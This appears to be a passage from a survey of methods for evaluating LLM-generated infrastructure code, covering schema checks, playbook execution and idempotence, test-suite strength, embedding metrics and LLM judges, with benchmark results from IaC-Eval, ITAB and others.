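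A specification defines which resources must exist, how they connect and which values are acceptable. In one task, the connection timeout may be anything from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds, and the request for daily backups requires a backup window at any time of day. The specifications average 37.5 lines. GPT-4, the best of the eight models tested in 2024, passed 19.4% of the tasks on the first attempt.

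Kon and colleagues left some requirements out of their checks to save work. If a task needs an access role, the check confirms that the role exists and that its policy is not empty, but does not test what the policy permits, so a role with the wrong permissions would pass.

*A Survey of using Large Language Models for Generating Infrastructure as Code* (2024) describes comparing Terraform's plan with a reference plan after anonymising details. Programs that are written differently match if they produce the same plan, but this method still allows only one design.

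### What validity checks can tell

Schema validation and dry runs need no reference answer and no work for each task, so they are the easiest checks to add. They are good at catching invented or missing settings. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, ran GPT-4o on the IaC-Eval tasks and found that only 37.1% of its programs passed Terraform's technical checks. Of the 774 errors they recorded, 94.5% were schema violations, most often the use of an argument that the resource does not have.

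A valid program can still do something other than what the user asked for. Of the 170 programs that passed the technical checks, 46 failed the check against the user's request. The build workflows in Doc2CI showed the same gap between validity and correctness.

Validity also becomes less informative as models improve. When Yang and colleagues turned generated designs into Terraform programs, about 90% were valid on the first attempt and 97% to 99% after one repair. This was true for every questioning method they compared, so validity alone would not have distinguished the methods, even though they differed by up to 17 points in similarity to the intended design.

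*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) counts validation, planning and policy failures separately. This is more useful than a single pass rate because a model that uses nonexistent arguments needs a different fix from one whose output doesn't match the request.

### Running playbooks, and running them again

Some errors appear only when the code runs. Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, give an example from Ansible, where the version number of an operating system is a string. One playbook sets a variable under this condition:

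```yaml
when: ansible_distribution_major_version == '7'
```

Another leaves out the quotes around the 7. The result is valid YAML and valid Ansible, but a comparison between a string and a number is always false, so Ansible skips the task. A later task then fails because the variable does not exist.

The ITAB benchmark has 126 tasks, taken from Stack Overflow questions, and 733 test cases. For each generated playbook, the software starts fresh containers in a known state, runs the playbook, and inspects the resulting files, services and settings. The benchmark accepts any playbook that reaches the required state, whichever modules it uses.

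A playbook must also be *idempotent*, meaning that running it again leaves the system unchanged. People run the same playbook many times, for example after adding a server. These two tasks both add an address to a file:

```yaml
- ansible.builtin.shell: echo "10.1.1.3 db" >> /etc/hosts
```

```yaml
- ansible.builtin.lineinfile:
    path: /etc/hosts
    line: "10.1.1.3 db"
```

The `shell` and `lineinfile` versions give the same result after one run on a new machine. A second run of the `shell` version adds the line again, while `lineinfile` leaves the file unchanged. A test that runs the playbook only once cannot detect this difference.

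Even a second run may miss a problem if the test checks only the final state. *NetAgentBench* (2026) describes a router configuration that first makes all interfaces passive, which stops them from contacting neighbouring routers, and then reactivates one. Applying it again gives the same final settings, but the router may briefly lose its connection to its neighbour along the way. A test can detect this only by monitoring the network during the change.

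Hassan and colleagues tested 14 open models with up to about 15 billion parameters. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 3.5% of the tasks on average with one attempt and 12.0% with ten. Little can be inferred from these rates about today's much larger models. The rates also depend on the setup, because the researchers asked for self-contained playbooks that work on four Linux distributions, which is more than many of the original questions required. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failures they sampled, 17% were output-format errors.

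Generated code for cloud infrastructure can be tested by deploying it. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) provides a benchmark of 153 deployable templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure language. Kon and colleagues avoided deployment because even simple configurations can take minutes to hours to deploy, and because successful deployment does not show that the user got what they asked for.

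### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Passing a test suite shows only that the code works in the cases the suite covers. In the best-known measurement of this problem, EvalPlus (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues gave HumanEval's tasks about 80 times as many tests. Pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts allowed, and some models changed places in the ranking. MBPP, another popular set of Python tasks, has only three tests per task in the version used by *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*.

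EvalPlus's extra tests reduce false positives, but they still depend on a reference, as SQL test suites do, because their expected outputs come from a reference solution.

Property checks can also be too strict. When Nekrasov and colleagues reviewed IaC-Eval in 2025, they corrected 117 of the 458 specifications, or 26%. Some contained errors, and others checked for details of the reference program that the task did not require. An overly strict specification rejects other correct designs, as a comparison with the reference would.

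Only 59% of the references completed Terraform's planning step, although Kon and colleagues reported testing every one. Some failed because their settings had since become outdated. Because cloud providers keep changing their services, a benchmark for infrastructure code needs maintenance that a set of Python puzzles does not.

Some of the remaining failures are debatable. After the corrections, Nekrasov and colleagues classified 42 cases in which GPT-4o's valid programs did not meet the user's intent. In ten of these, the program used an outdated resource. A team may have good reason to reject such code, but it might still do what the user asked.

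Tests may also omit requirements that the user took for granted. In the running example, a Service with `type: LoadBalancer` passes all three checks in the table, but on many clouds it also makes the application reachable from the internet. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds Checkov, a tool that looks for insecure settings, to the IaC-Eval tasks. Hase, Wang and colleagues report that models available in 2025 had improved in both syntax and agreement with the user's intent, so the low scores from 2024 are out of date.

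### What the better checks cost

On one machine, computing the text and structural scores for Xu and colleagues' problems takes 21.9 seconds, while running the unit tests takes more than ten hours. The difference in cost is small, however. Renting one discounted machine for the whole test run cost $0.71 in 2023, close to the $0.60 it cost to generate the answers with GPT-3.5. Using 64 discounted machines to finish sooner cost $2.20.

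Most of the effort is human work. Xu and colleagues spent 1,200 hours on their dataset, or about three and a half hours for each original problem. Kon and colleagues spent 1,720 hours on 458 tasks, or nearly four hours each. Both figures include writing the tasks and references, so the checks account for only part of the time. A structural comparison would also have needed the references.

Accepting structural matches without testing them saves little time. About 20% of GPT-4's answers to these problems matched the reference's structure, so skipping their tests would have saved roughly two of the ten hours. For weaker models, whose answers rarely matched, it would have saved almost nothing. Removing answers that fail to parse or violate the schema before testing is just as easy and may save more.

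Tests on a real cloud are more expensive and riskier, because they create resources that somebody has to pay for and delete. Nekrasov and colleagues replaced Amazon's services with LocalStack, an emulator that runs on the evaluator's own machine. It needs no cloud account and cannot create real resources by accident. It supports most but not all of Amazon's services, and it may accept something that the real service rejects.

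### Embedding scores

When tests are impractical, some evaluators use a neural network to compare the candidate with the reference. CodeBERTScore represents each token as an embedding that reflects the surrounding code. It pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. Two different names used in similar ways can therefore receive partial credit, which BLEU would not give.

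*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* tested CodeBERTScore on ten models' answers to HumanEval and MBPP. Its correlation with passing the tests was only 0.16, slightly lower than the 0.19 for plain edit similarity. Its rank correlation with edit similarity was much higher, at 0.72, so it seems to measure mainly how much the two texts look alike.

The scores are also hard to interpret because even bad answers score highly, so a large gap in pass rates can appear as a small gap in average scores. On HumanEval, WizardCoder-13B passed 2.4% of the tasks and averaged 0.74, while GPT-4 passed 66.5% and averaged 0.86.

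These results are from 2024, but embedding similarity was also a poor guide to validity in the 2026 Doc2CI study, which used a different embedding model.

Kon and colleagues compared their own checks with three other metrics. One of those metrics was a *model judge*, a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it is correct. The table shows results, in percent, for four of the eight models they tested.

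| Model | BLEU | CodeBERTScore | GPT-4 as judge | IaC-Eval's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.5 | 83.4 | 61.8 | 19.4 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 15.2 | 80.5 | 28.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.5 | 77.3 | 34.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 12.0 | 78.9 | 19.7 | 3.4 |

BLEU ranks all eight models in the same order as the checks, while CodeBERTScore puts GPT-3.5 sixth instead of third. Neither score is much use for judging a single answer, because correct and incorrect programs differed on average by only 8.3 points on BLEU and 6.9 on CodeBERTScore. BLEU's perfect ranking is also less impressive because the models differ so much in ability.

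### Model judges

An LLM judge needs no tests and can accept a design that nobody anticipated, which is useful when several answers are correct. In Kon and colleagues' experiment, however, GPT-4 accepted far too many wrong answers. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was between about 10% and 30%.

The table shows that GPT-4 accepted 61.8% of its own answers, but only 19.4% passed the checks. Its precision could not have been much higher, because even if it had recognised every correct answer, the figure would have been 19.4/61.8, or 31%. It does not seem to have favoured its own answers, since it overestimated the other models' success rates by similar or larger factors.

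Faulty checks may explain some of the apparent mistakes, because a quarter of the specifications later needed correction, but they are unlikely to explain most of them. In the corrected benchmark, only 37.1% of the programs written by GPT-4o, a later model, passed Terraform's technical checks, so a judge that accepted 62% of GPT-4's programs had probably approved many that Terraform would reject.

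GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its errors are a poor guide to how a current model would judge. An evaluator can measure a newer judge's precision by running a sample of the answers. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison, since a judge that accepts one model's mistakes more often than another's would distort the ranking. Running Terraform's technical checks first would remove the errors that software finds reliably, so the judge would only have to decide whether a valid design meets the request.
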